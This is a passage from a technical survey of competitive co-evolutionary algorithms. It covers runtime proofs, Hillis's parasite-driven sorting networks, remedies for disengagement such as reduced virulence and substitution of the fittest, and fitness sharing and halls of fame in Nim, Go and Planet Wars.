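1. Draw two pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), at random from the two current populations.
2. Keep the first pair if g(x₁, y₂) ≥ g(x₁, y₁) ≥ g(x₂, y₁), and otherwise keep the second.
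3. Copy the pair, flipping each bit with probability χ/n, and add the copies to the new populations.
4. Repeat until each new population has λ members.

The first pair passes the test in step 2 if y₁ does at least as well as y₂ against x₁, and x₁ does at least as well as x₂ against y₁. Neither player would then gain by switching to its strategy from the second pair. This comparison is intransitive in matching pennies. Lehre gives four pairs around the equilibrium in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

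Lehre proved that PDCoEA comes within εn ones of the equilibrium on each side in a number of interactions of order rλ³n, except with a probability of about 1/r, for any r that grows at most polynomially in n. The proof requires β to be smaller than ε, and α − ε to be at least 4/5. It also requires a population of at least 2,000 ln n on each side and a mutation rate that flips, on average, at most about 0.012 bits per copy. For strings of 100 bits, that means more than 9,000 strategies per side, and λ³n is then about 8 × 10¹³. The theorem is therefore much more useful for understanding how the time grows with n than for estimating how long a real run takes. He reports that in his experiments the algorithm found the exact equilibrium for every α and β, given suitable settings.

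The range of α and β also simplifies the proof. Random strings have about n/2 ones, which is above βn and below αn. Both populations first lose ones. Once enough x's have fewer than βn ones, the y's gain ones again until they have close to αn. The populations reach the target during their first lap, so the proof doesn't have to show that the laps shrink or that the populations stay at the target.

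Lehre also proved that too much mutation makes the algorithm fail on any problem that doesn't have a very large number of correct solutions. The limit is an average of ln 2, or about 0.69, flipped bits per copy. Selection copies even the best string at most twice per generation on average. When n is large and an average of χ bits flip per copy, a copy escapes mutation with probability e^(−χ), so above the limit each string leaves fewer than one perfect copy on average. The population therefore loses the good strings it finds, and the search almost certainly takes exponential time. The proofs don't cover most mutation rates between 0.012 and 0.69.

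*Runtime Analysis of a Co-Evolutionary Algorithm* (Hevia Fajardo, Lehre and Lin, 2023) analyses a search with a single pair that flips one bit at a time and keeps the change if the new pair passes Lehre's test. On a slightly modified Bilinear game with α and β close to 1/2, the search finds the equilibrium in expected time of at most order n^1.5. Selection contributes almost nothing to this, because it moves the pair round the equilibrium without bringing it closer. As in matching pennies with mutation, random bit flips bring the pair to the equilibrium by pulling both strings towards n/2 ones.

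The pair then quickly moves away from the equilibrium again. Its regret per step stays at around n^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. A string about √n ones away from the equilibrium can lose that much to the best reply, and random strings are typically that far away. Storing promising solutions in an archive reduces the regret considerably, although in an intransitive game, comparing candidates against the wrong opponents may cause the archive to keep a worse solution.

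As the previous section explained, scoring by average payoff leads to exponential time on a whole-number version of Bilinear, while scoring by worst payoff does not. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre traced the difference to the few generations in which the search crosses from one side of the equilibrium to another. Average scoring increases the distance to the equilibrium at these crossings and worst-case scoring reduces it, while both keep it roughly constant at other times. They saw the same contrast in experiments with real numbers and bit strings. The number of games grew extremely fast with average scoring, even for starting distances below ten, but more slowly than the square of the distance with worst-case scoring, for distances of up to 250.

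Populations have a proven advantage in the game where a solution passes a test if it has at least as many ones as the test. Lehre and Lin (2025), in *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms*, showed that with low mutation rates and large populations, PDCoEA finds the exact optimum of this game in polynomial time with high probability. Algorithms that keep a single pair do not achieve this. Proofs now also cover Nim-like games (Benford and Lehre, 2025, *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*). *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* leaves open the running time of its co-evolutionary method for games where players see only noisy payoffs from their moves.

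### DefendIt: the same algorithm on a harder game

Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt*, tested PDCoEA on a game that is too complex for such proofs. In DefendIt, an attacker and a defender compete for several resources, such as the computers in a network. Before the game starts, each player fixes a complete schedule of when to make a move to seize each resource. The defender owns everything at first. A resource changes hands if the player who doesn't own it makes a move on it and the owner doesn't. Otherwise, the owner keeps it. Players earn the value of each resource for every time step in which they own it. Every move has a cost, and a player who exceeds the budget gets minus the number of moves made instead of any earnings.

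A fixed schedule is vulnerable to an opponent who moves one step later, so the best schedule depends on the opponent's. Finding it is hard even when the opponent never changes. Lehre and colleagues proved that deciding whether a schedule can reach a given payoff against a known opponent is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Because absolute fitness is impractical to compute, they ran two algorithms side by side and regularly collected the champions of both. They judged each algorithm by the best worst-case result that any of its current strategies achieved against all the opposing champions collected so far. This is fairer than relative fitness within a single run, but it can still miss a weakness that neither algorithm has learned to exploit.

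The main experiments used 10 resources and 40 time steps, so each schedule was 400 bits long. PDCoEA kept 500 strategies per side and flipped an average of 0.3 bits in each copy. A search with one attacker and one defender was ahead for the first 20,000 games, but PDCoEA then caught up and was significantly better from 50,000 games onwards. PDCoEA also overtook an algorithm that makes 500 mutated copies of a single parent on each side and keeps the one with the best worst-case result. Among populations of up to 100, slightly larger ones had better results at a given time, but the advantage disappeared by the end of the run.

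Payoffs eventually levelled off, but the populations kept changing. In one run, the median payoffs of attackers and defenders were still fluctuating along with the populations' make-up after more than 270,000 games. A plot of the schedules showed some order in these changes. By generation 647, the two sides no longer competed for the most expensive resources, kept taking the mid-priced ones from each other, and clashed directly over the cheapest. Lehre and colleagues admit they could not clearly analyse the full dynamics.

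Players with larger budgets could tolerate more mutation. When both players had budgets of 280, most strategies stayed within budget only if copies had fewer than about 0.44 flipped bits on average. With budgets of 2,800, the limit was about 0.7, and with 28,000 it was at least 1.0, the highest rate tested. A small budget requires nearly all bits to be zero, and frequent mutation keeps turning zeros into ones. The limit of at least 1.0 does not contradict the proven limit of 0.69, which applies to finding one of a relatively small number of solutions, because a large budget allows a huge number of schedules. One player's limit could also shift when only the opponent's budget changed.

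## Hillis's sorting networks: test cases that evolve against solutions

A programmer might want good strategies for both players in matching pennies or DefendIt, but in the experiment that made co-evolution popular, only one population was meant to be useful. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, bred procedures for sorting 16 numbers alongside a second population of test lists that exposed their faults. Sorting also has an absolute standard, because a computer can check a finished procedure on every case that matters.

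### Sorting networks and how to check them

A sorting network sorts a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of steps called exchanges. The numbers sit on parallel lines, one per line. Each exchange compares the numbers on two given lines and swaps them if the larger one is on the upper line. The sequence never depends on earlier results, which makes sorting networks convenient for hardware and parallel computing. The aim is to sort every list with as few exchanges as possible.

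A network that sorts four numbers needs at least five exchanges, for example between lines 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and then 2 and 3. If the list is 3, 1, 4, 2, the first two exchanges leave it unchanged, the next two produce 1, 3, 2, 4, and the last produces 1, 2, 3, 4.

Sixteen different numbers can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways, but a network that sorts all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 strings of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen numbers. To see why, suppose that a network fails on some list and leaves a larger number b above a smaller number a. Replacing every number greater than a with 1 and the rest with 0 never reverses the order of two numbers, so the ones and zeros move through the network as the original numbers did, except possibly for swaps between equal symbols, which don't change the output. The output then has a 1 above a 0, so the network also fails on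 that string of zeros and ones.

Faults in a nearly correct network are hard to find by chance. Without its last exchange, the four-input network still sorts all of the 16 strings except 1010 and 0101. A 16-input network that fails on 100 of its 65,536 strings would pass 20 randomly chosen tests 97 per cent of the time.

### Hillis's experiment

Hillis chose 16 inputs because people had repeatedly beaten records that others thought final. The table compares their networks with his.

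| Network for 16 inputs | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, best without parasites | 65 |
| Hillis, best with parasites | 61 |

Each of Hillis's individuals carried two copies of a list of 60 exchanges. Where the copies agreed, the network contained the exchange once, and where they differed it contained both, so networks had between 60 and 120 exchanges. Hillis allowed the longer ones because it may be easier to shorten a working network than to repair a short faulty one. He gave every individual the same first 32 exchanges, with which most of the best known networks begin, so the search started with a large part of the human-designed solution. He filled the other places at random. With 120 possible pairs of lines, there are about 10⁵⁸ ways to fill the remaining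 28 places of a 60-exchange network, compared with 10¹²⁵ for all 60.

The population of 65,536 networks occupied a grid whose opposite edges were joined. In the runs without parasites, which lasted up to 5,000 generations, each network's score was the share of a random sample of tests that it sorted. The better half of the population reproduced, each individual mated with one nearby, and the offspring replaced their parents. Typically, one good network or a few equally good ones appeared early and spread. Each type took over a region of the grid, crosses between regions produced defective networks, and progress stopped.

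Hillis then placed a parasite, a set of 10 to 20 test cases, at every grid point. Each parasite's score was the number of its test cases that the network at the same point failed to sort, and the network's score depended on how many it sorted. Parasites reproduced in the same way as networks.

Hillis gave two explanations for the improvement from 65 exchanges to 61. The first is that parasites keep the networks from settling on an imperfect design. Once a faulty type becomes common, tests that expose its fault score well and spread, and the type loses its advantage. Matching pennies has the same dynamic but makes no progress, because neither heads nor tails can be improved. In sorting, a network that passes both the old and the new tests can exist, so the pressure can lead to a better design. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but Hillis saw no such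 tendency in runs with parasites, even after tens of thousands of generations.

His second explanation is that evolved tests save computation. After a few generations, almost all viable networks sorted most of the random tests, so those tests were little help in telling better networks from worse ones. Parasites concentrate on tests that some networks still fail, so a few tests per network are enough. Testing every network on every string would take 4.3 billion tests per generation, while giving each network 10 to 20 tests takes about one million.

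Green's record still stood in August 2026. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists 60 exchanges as the best known size for 16 inputs and reports that an independent computer search matched Green's network. Nobody has proved that 60 is the minimum, and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, in *Minimal number of comparisons needed for n-element sorting network*, lists it as a conjecture. *Optimal sorting networks*, a page on open problems last checked on 10 August 2026, gives proven minimum sizes only up to 12 inputs, which need 39 exchanges. By a known theorem, each input from the 13th to the 16th adds at least four more, so 16 inputs need at least 55.

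### How much of the gain came from co-evolution?

Hillis's comparison is weak evidence for either explanation. He writes that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he reports only the best network from each method, without the number of runs or the spread of their results. The number of runs matters because the best of 50 runs will usually beat the best of five, even if the methods are equally good.

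Adding parasites also made the tests vary over time and across the grid, and it reduced the computation per generation, which made longer runs practical. Hillis tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but says only that evolving them gave the most interesting results. Networks mated locally with and without parasites, so the grid alone cannot explain the difference in results, though it may have been necessary for the parasites to help.

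Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, made a better-controlled comparison on another problem, a larger version of the task that Yo and de Jong studied. At each step, a rule updates a row of 149 cells, each 0 or 1, setting each cell's next value from its current value and those of its three neighbours on either side. Within 320 steps, the row should become all ones if it started with more ones than zeros, and all zeros otherwise.

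Both of their searches placed 900 rules and 900 starting rows on a 30 by 30 grid, and scored each rule on the nine rows at its own point and the eight surrounding ones. Each search ran for 5,000 generations, or 40.5 million tests. The only difference was that one search bred its new starting rows from the previous generation's rows, while the other generated them at random every time. So the search without co-evolution also had a grid and changing tests.

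Pagie and Mitchell counted the runs that found a "particle" strategy, the most sophisticated kind known, in which moving patterns carry information along the row. Co-evolution produced such a strategy in 86 of 100 runs, and random tests produced one in two runs. The other runs stopped at a cruder strategy, which answers "more zeros" unless it finds a long block of ones, or the reverse. Co-evolving tests exploited this with rows that had few ones overall but enough in a single block to mislead the rule.

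To find out how much these misleading blocks mattered, Pagie and Mitchell ran a third version in which a test inherited only its number of ones, and the program placed them at random. Particle strategies then appeared in 23 of 100 runs. The exact patterns therefore accounted for most of the advantage, although evolving the number of ones also helped, probably because it adjusted the difficulty to the rules' ability. The patterns also lowered accuracy on random rows. In runs that found particle strategies, the best ones classified 76 per cent of these rows correctly with the original method and 80 per cent with the third version. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the original method trained rules on unusual rows at the expense of ordinary ones, a mild form of overspecialisation.

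These results support Hillis's first explanation, at least for this task. Many kinds of strategy also survived together under co-evolution, whereas with random tests each better strategy took over the whole population. Pagie and Mitchell could not tell whether this diversity caused the success or only accompanied it.

Both searches in their comparison used a grid, so it does not measure the grid's effect. They cite earlier work by Pagie and Paulien Hogeweg, who ran a similar co-evolutionary model with and without mixing the individuals across the grid. With continuous mixing, the populations cycled. Tests alternated between mostly ones and mostly zeros, and rules alternated between always answering "ones" and always answering "zeros". When individuals stayed near their parents, different types could persist in different places, the cycling died out, and good general rules evolved. Locality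 may have helped Hillis's parasites in the same way, but he reports no run with parasites but no local mating.

### Disengagement

Parasites can also be too effective. If every network fails all its tests, the populations disengage, and the program has to choose parents at random even though some networks are closer to correct than others. Selection no longer removes harmful mutations, so both populations drift and can lose earlier progress.

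Disengagement is most likely when one side has the easier task. In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock expect this asymmetry in sorting, at least early on, because difficult lists are much easier to find than good sorting networks. Hillis's design probably reduced the danger, because his networks started with 32 useful exchanges and could earn partial credit on a set of 10 to 20 tests.

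Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated the problem in a game where the player with more ones wins. A host was a string of 100 bits, and a parasite was two such strings, with a position counting as a one if either string had a one there. Mutation alone leads to an average of 50 ones in hosts and 75 in parasites. Each population had 25 members, all starting as zeros, and each member's score came from games against a random sample of opponents. In a typical run both sides improved quickly, but by about generation 75 every parasite was beating every host. Hosts then drifted back to around 50 ones and parasites to around 75, and the populations did not engage again until about generation 450.

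Parasites with three strings drift to an average of 87.5 ones. They disengaged within a generation or two and stayed disengaged. By the binomial distribution, a random host has more ones than a random two-string parasite about once in 14,000 games, often enough for chance to restart selection eventually. Against a three-string parasite, this happens only about once in three billion games.

Small populations make disengagement more likely, because fewer individuals have to be outmatched for it to happen. If each population has only one member, there are never two scores to compare within a population.

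### Reduced virulence

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to reward parasites most for winning often, but not always. The idea comes from biology. The common cold spreads through contact between people, so a virus that leaves its host well enough to meet others can spread further than one that confines the host to bed. Mosquitoes carry malaria from person to person, so the malaria parasite can disable its host and still spread.

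If x is a parasite's score as a share of the maximum, and v is a virulence setting between 0.5 and 1, its fitness for selection is

f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v².

The formula reaches its highest value, 1, when x = v. With v = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters of its contests scores 2 − 1 = 1, while one that wins them all scores 2.67 − 1.78 = 0.89.

| Share of contests won | v = 1 | v = 0.75 | v = 0.5 |
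|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With v = 1, the ranking is the same as under ordinary scoring. With v = 0.75, winning everything is worth the same as winning half. Tournament selection uses only the ranking, so even the small difference between 0.89 and 1 is enough to favour the less successful parasite. But the formula cannot separate parasites that all have the same score, so it has to act before disengagement is complete.

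In the game of counting ones, Cartlidge and Bullock rewarded parasites most when hosts won a quarter of the contests. The populations stayed engaged, even with three-string parasites, and both sides reached more ones than under ordinary scoring. The hosts still did not reach 100, and Cartlidge and Bullock suspected that the permanent restraint on the parasites was the reason.

They then evolved sorting networks for 13 inputs with 45 exchanges, the smallest number known. An earlier co-evolutionary search had set that record, which still stood in August 2026. Each network faced one parasite with 40 lists, and the experimenters measured the network's absolute fitness on every string of zeros and ones. They compared ordinary scoring with reduced virulence in 30 runs for each population size and gave every size the same computing time.

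With populations of 25, reduced virulence produced clearly better networks. The advantage shrank at 50 and again at 100, as one would expect if the method works by preventing disengagement. Changing the mutation rate or tournament size made little difference. Cartlidge and Bullock call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because they did not show directly that the sorting populations had disengaged. If the trend continues, the method would have helped little with Hillis's population of 65,536.

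In these sorting runs, x was a parasite's score relative to the best parasite of its generation. The best parasite therefore always had x = 1, and it lost fitness even when the networks failed to sort only a few of its lists. A fixed setting can hold parasites back when the networks need stronger opposition.

A later method, autonomous virulence adaptation, adjusts v during the run. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, give its rule as

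vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + Δₜ, where Δₜ = 0.3Δₜ₋₁ + 0.0125 × 0.7 × (0.56 − X̄ₜ)

and X̄ₜ is the population's average score. Virulence falls when the population wins more than 56 per cent of its contests and rises when it wins less. After the first few generations, in which v can change much faster, a population that keeps winning 90 per cent lowers its v by about 0.004 per generation. According to Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, earlier experiments with this method produced good sorting networks and maze navigators with much less computation than a method that stores old opponents. Fitness sharing, which gives more credit for beating opponents that few others can beat, is another way to keep scores informative.

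### Substitution of the fittest

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge proposed a method with no settings to tune. It helps the losing population and holds back the winning one whenever the gap between them grows:

1. Calculate δ, the difference between the two populations' average scores.
2. If δ has not risen since the last generation, select parents as usual.
3. If it has risen, calculate κ = n × δ^(1/δ), rounded up, where n is the population size.
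4. In the losing population, replace the κ weakest members with the κ strongest, and add δ to every score, up to a maximum of 1.
5. In the winning population, replace the κ strongest members with the κ weakest, and subtract δ from every score, down to a minimum of 0.
6. Select parents using the new scores.

If two populations of 25 average 0.75 and 0.25, then δ is 0.5 and κ is 25 × 0.5² = 6.25, which rounds up to 7. At δ = 0.3, the method replaces only one member on each side. At δ = 1, κ equals the whole population and nothing changes, so this method too works only before disengagement is complete.

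Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge tested it on strings of 100 bits, where the string with more ones again wins. They created asymmetry by making mutation more likely to produce ones in parasites than in hosts. In an example without any remedy, three quarters of the parasites' mutations produced ones, but only a quarter of the hosts' did. Both populations reached about 50 ones by generation 150, but then they disengaged and the hosts fell back to about 25.

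The experimenters compared substitution with autonomous virulence adaptation over many combinations of mutation bias, with 50 runs of 1,000 generations for each. Substitution kept the populations engaged throughout all 50 runs in 38 combinations, compared with 12 for virulence adaptation. But this did not lead to better solutions. Hosts reached 100 ones in at least 40 of the 50 runs in 20 combinations with substitution and 21 with virulence adaptation. One reason is that under virulence adaptation, some populations disengaged only after the hosts had found the optimum. When the bias was very large, virulence adaptation also brought hosts closer to 100 ones than substitution did.

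The comparison was somewhat unfair to virulence adaptation, whose settings came from runs of 750 generations and a narrower range of biases. It also covered only a simple game of counting ones, and Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge wanted tests on sorting networks and mazes before calling substitution reliable. They saw substitution abruptly eliminate lines of parasites that had moved far ahead of the rest, and warned that this might cause sudden disengagement in more realistic problems. An eliminated parasite is easy to replace in the counting game, where any string with as many ones is equally strong, but in sorting it might hold the only test that exposes a particular fault.

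## Nim and 3-D tic-tac-toe: fitness sharing and the hall of fame

A strategy is worth keeping if it is the only one that can beat some opponent, even if it loses most of its other games. Rosin and Belew (1995) used this idea in *Methods for Competitive Co-Evolution* to build a scoring rule called competitive fitness sharing. Their longer paper, *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997), combines the rule with shared sampling (a way to choose opponents) and the hall of fame (an archive of past champions). Rosin and Belew call a population the hosts while the program is scoring it and the parasites while it supplies the opponents. The two populations take turns in these roles, so all three methods can apply to both.

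### Competitive fitness sharing

Ordinary relative fitness gives a host the same credit for every parasite it beats. Under competitive fitness sharing, each parasite is worth one point in total, and the hosts that beat it split the point equally. If N(j) hosts beat parasite j, the score of host i is

f(i) = the sum of 1/N(j) over all parasites j that host i beats.

The table shows four hosts that have each played four parasites.

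| Host | Parasite 1 | Parasite 2 | Parasite 3 | Parasite 4 | Wins | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | win | win | win | loss | 3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 |
| B | win | win | win | loss | 3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 |
| C | win | win | loss | loss | 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67 |
| D | loss | loss | win | win | 2 | 1/3 + 1 = 1.33 |

D has fewer wins than A and B but the highest shared score, because no other host beats parasite 4. Ordinary scoring would tie D with C for last place, and selection could easily remove D. Parasite 4 would then win every game and spread. If D reproduces instead, crossover can combine its ability to beat parasite 4 with the abilities of A and B.

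D's advantage shrinks as D becomes more common. If a second copy of D replaced C, the two copies would split the point for parasite 4. Each D would then score 0.75, while A and B would score 1.25. The rule therefore protects rare abilities without letting the individuals that have them take over the population.

It does not stop cycling, as matching pennies shows. Suppose that a share x of the hosts and a share y of the parasites play heads, and that hosts win if the coins match. A host that plays heads beats a share y of the parasites and splits each point with a share x of the hosts, so its score is proportional to y/x. For tails, the score is proportional to (1 − y)/(1 − x). If offspring are proportional to these scores, the next shares are

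x′ = y and y′ = 1 − x.

From (0.70, 0.50), the populations move to (0.50, 0.30), (0.30, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.70), and then return to the start. The outward spiral of ordinary selection disappears because each type earns more as it becomes rarer. But the populations still circle the equilibrium without approaching it, and in a finite population chance would push them off this cycle.

Fitness sharing also depends on some host winning. If no host beats parasite 4, none receives its point, and if every host beats every parasite, all hosts score the same. *Caring versus Sharing*, an early paper on reduced virulence, names fitness sharing and the hall of fame among the remedies for the faults of co-evolution, and says that few of these remedies deal with disengagement.

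### Shared sampling

Fitness sharing needs enough games to show who can beat whom, but playing every opponent is often too expensive. Shared sampling uses the results of the previous generation to pick a small, varied set of opponents. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, describe the steps:

1. Choose the individual that beat the most opponents in the previous generation.
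2. Add the individual that did well against the opponents that the first choice did not handle well.
3. Continue in the same way until the sample is large enough.

Suppose that the four hosts in the table serve as opponents for the parasites, and that the program can use only two of them. It might first choose A, which ties with B for the most wins, and then add D, the only host that beats parasite 4. Together, A and D beat all four parasites. A and B have identical results, so testing against both would give no more information than testing against one. A random pair would include D only half the time.

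The method can use only differences that earlier games revealed, so a new weakness that no opponent exploited in the previous generation does not affect the choice.

### The hall of fame

The other two methods use only opponents that still exist. If one kind of opponent dies out, hosts can lose the ability to beat it without losing any fitness, and that kind can later return and win. The hall of fame prevents some of this forgetting. It permanently stores the best individual of each generation, and the program tests new strategies against a sample of these champions as well as current opponents.

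In Lubberts and Miikkulainen's version, the champion is the individual with the most wins instead of the one with the highest shared score. The individual with the highest shared score could be a specialist like D. They sample the hall of fame at random because Rosin had found that shared sampling did no better there.

In matching pennies, a hall of fame that covers several cycles contains champions of both types. Heads and tails score about the same against a balanced sample, which weakens the pressure to switch. The hall thus resembles the averaging over generations described earlier, but it stores one champion per generation instead of the whole population. Testing against earlier opponents promotes historical progress, as *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* notes. It does not protect against opponents that neither population has produced yet.

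Testing strategies against the whole hall of fame takes more games each generation as the hall grows. Over 250 generations, each slot in the population needs about 31,000 games if its occupant plays every stored champion, compared with fewer than 2,500 if it plays a random sample of ten per generation. But by the end of such a run, a sample of ten includes any particular champion only about 4 per cent of the time, so a weakness that only one old champion exploits can go undetected for many generations.

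Another disadvantage of playing the whole hall is that the current opponent counts for less as the hall grows. If a strategy plays one current opponent and all stored champions, the current opponent accounts for half of the score in generation 2 but only a hundredth in generation 100. Casas reports that Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who co-evolved predator and prey robots, worried about this loss of pressure from current opponents.

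Similar champions make the problem worse, because extra games against them take computing time but add little information. If 198 of 200 champions play alike, a random sample of ten leaves out the other two 90 per cent of the time. When a sample includes one of them, the result against it counts for only a tenth of an ordinary average, so selection mostly rewards beating the common type.

### The experiments on Nim and tic-tac-toe

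Rosin and Belew tested their methods on Nim and 3-D tic-tac-toe. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more coins from a single pile, and a player who cannot move loses. The web page *Nim* describes three piles of 3, 5 and 7 coins as a popular starting position. If the pile sizes are written in binary and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making the number of ones in every column even.

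For piles of 3, 5 and 7, the binary numbers are 011, 101 and 111. Only the last column has an odd number of 1s, and taking one coin from any pile makes that number even. So 3 of the 15 possible first moves are right.

Rosin and Belew used Nim with four piles. According to Benford and Lehre, Rosin and Belew's strategies recorded an evaluation for every possible position, and the pair found Nim difficult for co-evolution even though such strategies are easy to combine by crossover. Hester explains in the university lecture slides *CS344M Autonomous Multiagent Systems* that the search stopped once it achieved perfect play. With well-tuned settings, it could find a perfect solution after about 150 million games, according to a passage from Rosin and Belew's work in the blog post *methods for competitive co evolution* (2005).

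In the same passage, Rosin and Belew give one reason for the delay. The first population spent much of its time on strategies with a wrong opening move, which could never be perfect but were hard to beat if most of their other moves were good. For example, a player facing piles of 3, 5 and 7 coins might wrongly open by taking the whole pile of 7. The opponent then has eight possible replies, and the only winning one is to take two coins from the pile of 5. If the opponent misses this reply or makes a mistake later, the first player can still win. A strategy with the right opening and weak play afterwards may therefore have lower relative fitness than one with a wrong opening and strong play afterwards. Rosin and Belew report that the search eventually perfected a strategy with a correct opening.

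The blog post suggests starting many games from random positions when evolving Go players, so that strategies can learn to play the middle and endgame well whatever their opening. This would help with the same problem in Nim, because a strategy could earn credit for handling a position that its own opening never reaches.

Even four piles of seven coins have only 4,096 positions, and backward induction needs to label each just once, so the 150 million games are not evidence that co-evolution is an efficient way to solve Nim. As in Koza's game, the known solution is useful mainly because it provides an absolute standard.

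Three-dimensional tic-tac-toe is a much larger game than Nim. Players try to complete a straight line in a cube of cells, usually with four cells along each edge, or 64 in total. Each cell can be empty or belong to either player, which gives about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements, although many cannot occur in a real game. A strategy cannot store a separate evaluation for each arrangement, and no short rule like the one for Nim identifies the winning moves. The figure of 150 million games applies only to Nim, so it does not indicate how well the methods work on this larger game.

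### Removing one method at a time

Lubberts and Miikkulainen measured the effect of each of the three methods on a program learning Go on a small board. Go players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy groups. Each strategy was a neural network, a set of connected units that used the position of the stones to rate every point on the board. The network played on the legal point with the highest rating. An evolutionary method called SANE bred 2,000 units and 200 blueprints, each specifying which 100 units to combine into a network.

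Hosts had to beat as many parasites as possible, while parasites only had to exploit a weakness in some host. The program also gave the weaker side extra points, one at a time, to keep the contest close. This handicap counters disengagement but depends on Go's scoring system.

In one comparison, co-evolved networks from a typical run took 5 generations to beat Gnugo, a public Go program. Networks that evolved directly against Gnugo took 18 generations and then almost stopped improving. From about generation 7, the co-evolved networks could beat all the networks that had evolved against Gnugo.

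Lubberts and Miikkulainen then switched off one method at a time and counted the generations needed to beat Gnugo.

| Method switched off | Average generations to beat Gnugo |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Hall of fame | 12 |
| Shared sampling | 20 |
| Fitness sharing | 29 |

All three methods helped, and fitness sharing appears to have helped most. However, beating Gnugo was a low standard, since the program was apparently not designed for such small boards, and human players could still beat the evolved networks fairly easily. The averages also come without the number of runs or the spread of results, and they count generations instead of games. Testing against a hall of fame adds games to every generation, so the saving in computation could be smaller than the saving in generations.

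The comparison is especially limited for the hall of fame, because each side has only a handful of past champions after seven generations. The experiment therefore measures the value of a small hall of fame early in a run, before old champions become numerous or repetitive. In a typical run of 250 generations, later hosts tended to beat more of the parasite champions, but they still lost to or tied with some, including much older ones.

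Later work on 5 by 5 Go combined single-population co-evolution with temporal difference learning, which adjusts a strategy's evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of the positions that follow. In *Coevolutionary Temporal Difference Learning for Small-Board Go*, Krawiec and Szubert found that the combination produced players that beat those from either method alone. *Co-evolving Real-Time Strategy Game Micro* (2018) used two populations and all three of Rosin and Belew's methods to evolve the control of units in video-game battles. Simple co-evolution already did better than random control, but the three methods were meant to give better results in less time.

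### Planet Wars and the choice of champions

In Planet Wars, the video game for Google's 2010 AI contest, players send fleets of ships to capture planets, which produce more ships. Nogueira Collazo, Cotta and Fernández-Leiva (2014), in *Virtual player design using self-learning via competitive coevolutionary algorithms*, used the game to study how a program should manage its hall of fame. In their earlier work on a simpler game, versions that limited the hall's size and kept its members varied performed better than versions that did neither, but the populations still cycled.

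They blamed this partly on how the program measured a champion's strength. A strategy can do well against a fixed set of old champions by exploiting weaknesses specific to them. If it then joins the hall of fame, later strategies have to adapt to a champion that may be weak against other opponents.

Their remedy was a second archive, the "hall of celebrities", which holds expert programs that do not evolve. It contains the sample players supplied with the contest and one strong program from another team. Candidates first play the old champions. Those that do well then face a randomly chosen expert on several maps, and enter the hall of fame only if they win three times. Some versions of the algorithm also remove champions that are weak or too similar to the others.

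Nogueira Collazo and colleagues conclude that the experts reduced the cycling and that the method produced competitive players. However, someone has to supply the experts, and if they all have the same weakness, the panel could admit champions that share it.

### What theorists have proved for Nim-like games

Nim is an impartial game because both players have the same moves available. Tic-tac-toe and Go are not impartial, because the two players place different marks or stones. Benford and Lehre's general bound covers impartial games with a finite number of positions and no chance, in which play never returns to an earlier position and a player who cannot move loses.

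Even very small games of this kind can be intransitive. Suppose that a single pile has six coins and each player must take one or two. A strategy is then a string of six digits, in which the first digit is the number of coins to take when one is left, the second when two are left, and so on. Strategy 111121 beats 122112, which beats 121222, which beats 111121, whoever moves first. (With one coin left, every strategy has to take one.)

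Unlike heads and tails in matching pennies, these strategies can be improved. Perfect play leaves the opponent a multiple of three coins, and each string breaks this rule once: 111121 with two coins left, 122112 with five and 121222 with four. A strategy that makes none of these mistakes wins every game in which it moves second. The search can therefore escape the cycle if it finds the right move for each position and keeps it.

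Benford and Lehre analysed an algorithm that does this with one population playing against itself. Instead of storing strategies, it stores a probability for every move in every position:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all legal moves in each position.
2. Create two strategies by drawing a move for each position, play them against each other and keep the winner.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are μ winners.
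4. Set each move's probability to its share among the winners, but never let it fall below a small minimum γ.
5. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities.

A formula for the winners shows what selection does to a single move. Let p be the probability of moving from position u to position v, and r the chance that a game reaches u. Let w(u) and w(v) be the chances that the player to move wins from each position. The expected share of the move among the winners is

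p × [1 + r × (1 − w(v) − w(u))].

A move becomes more probable if it leaves the opponent in a position that usually loses. For example, if r = 0.2, w(u) = 0.5 and w(v) = 0.1, its probability rises by 8 per cent. The formula is a form of the replicator equation used above for matching pennies, but the chances of winning now depend on how the population plays in later positions.

Because of this dependence, the search learns the game from the end backwards. Selection first favours the moves that win at once. When most strategies play these positions correctly, the results also identify the right moves one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Once later play is reliable, selection consistently favours the correct move in a position, however the population plays before reaching it. Learning can therefore accumulate instead of cycling as it can in matching pennies, where the better move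 changes whenever the opponents change.

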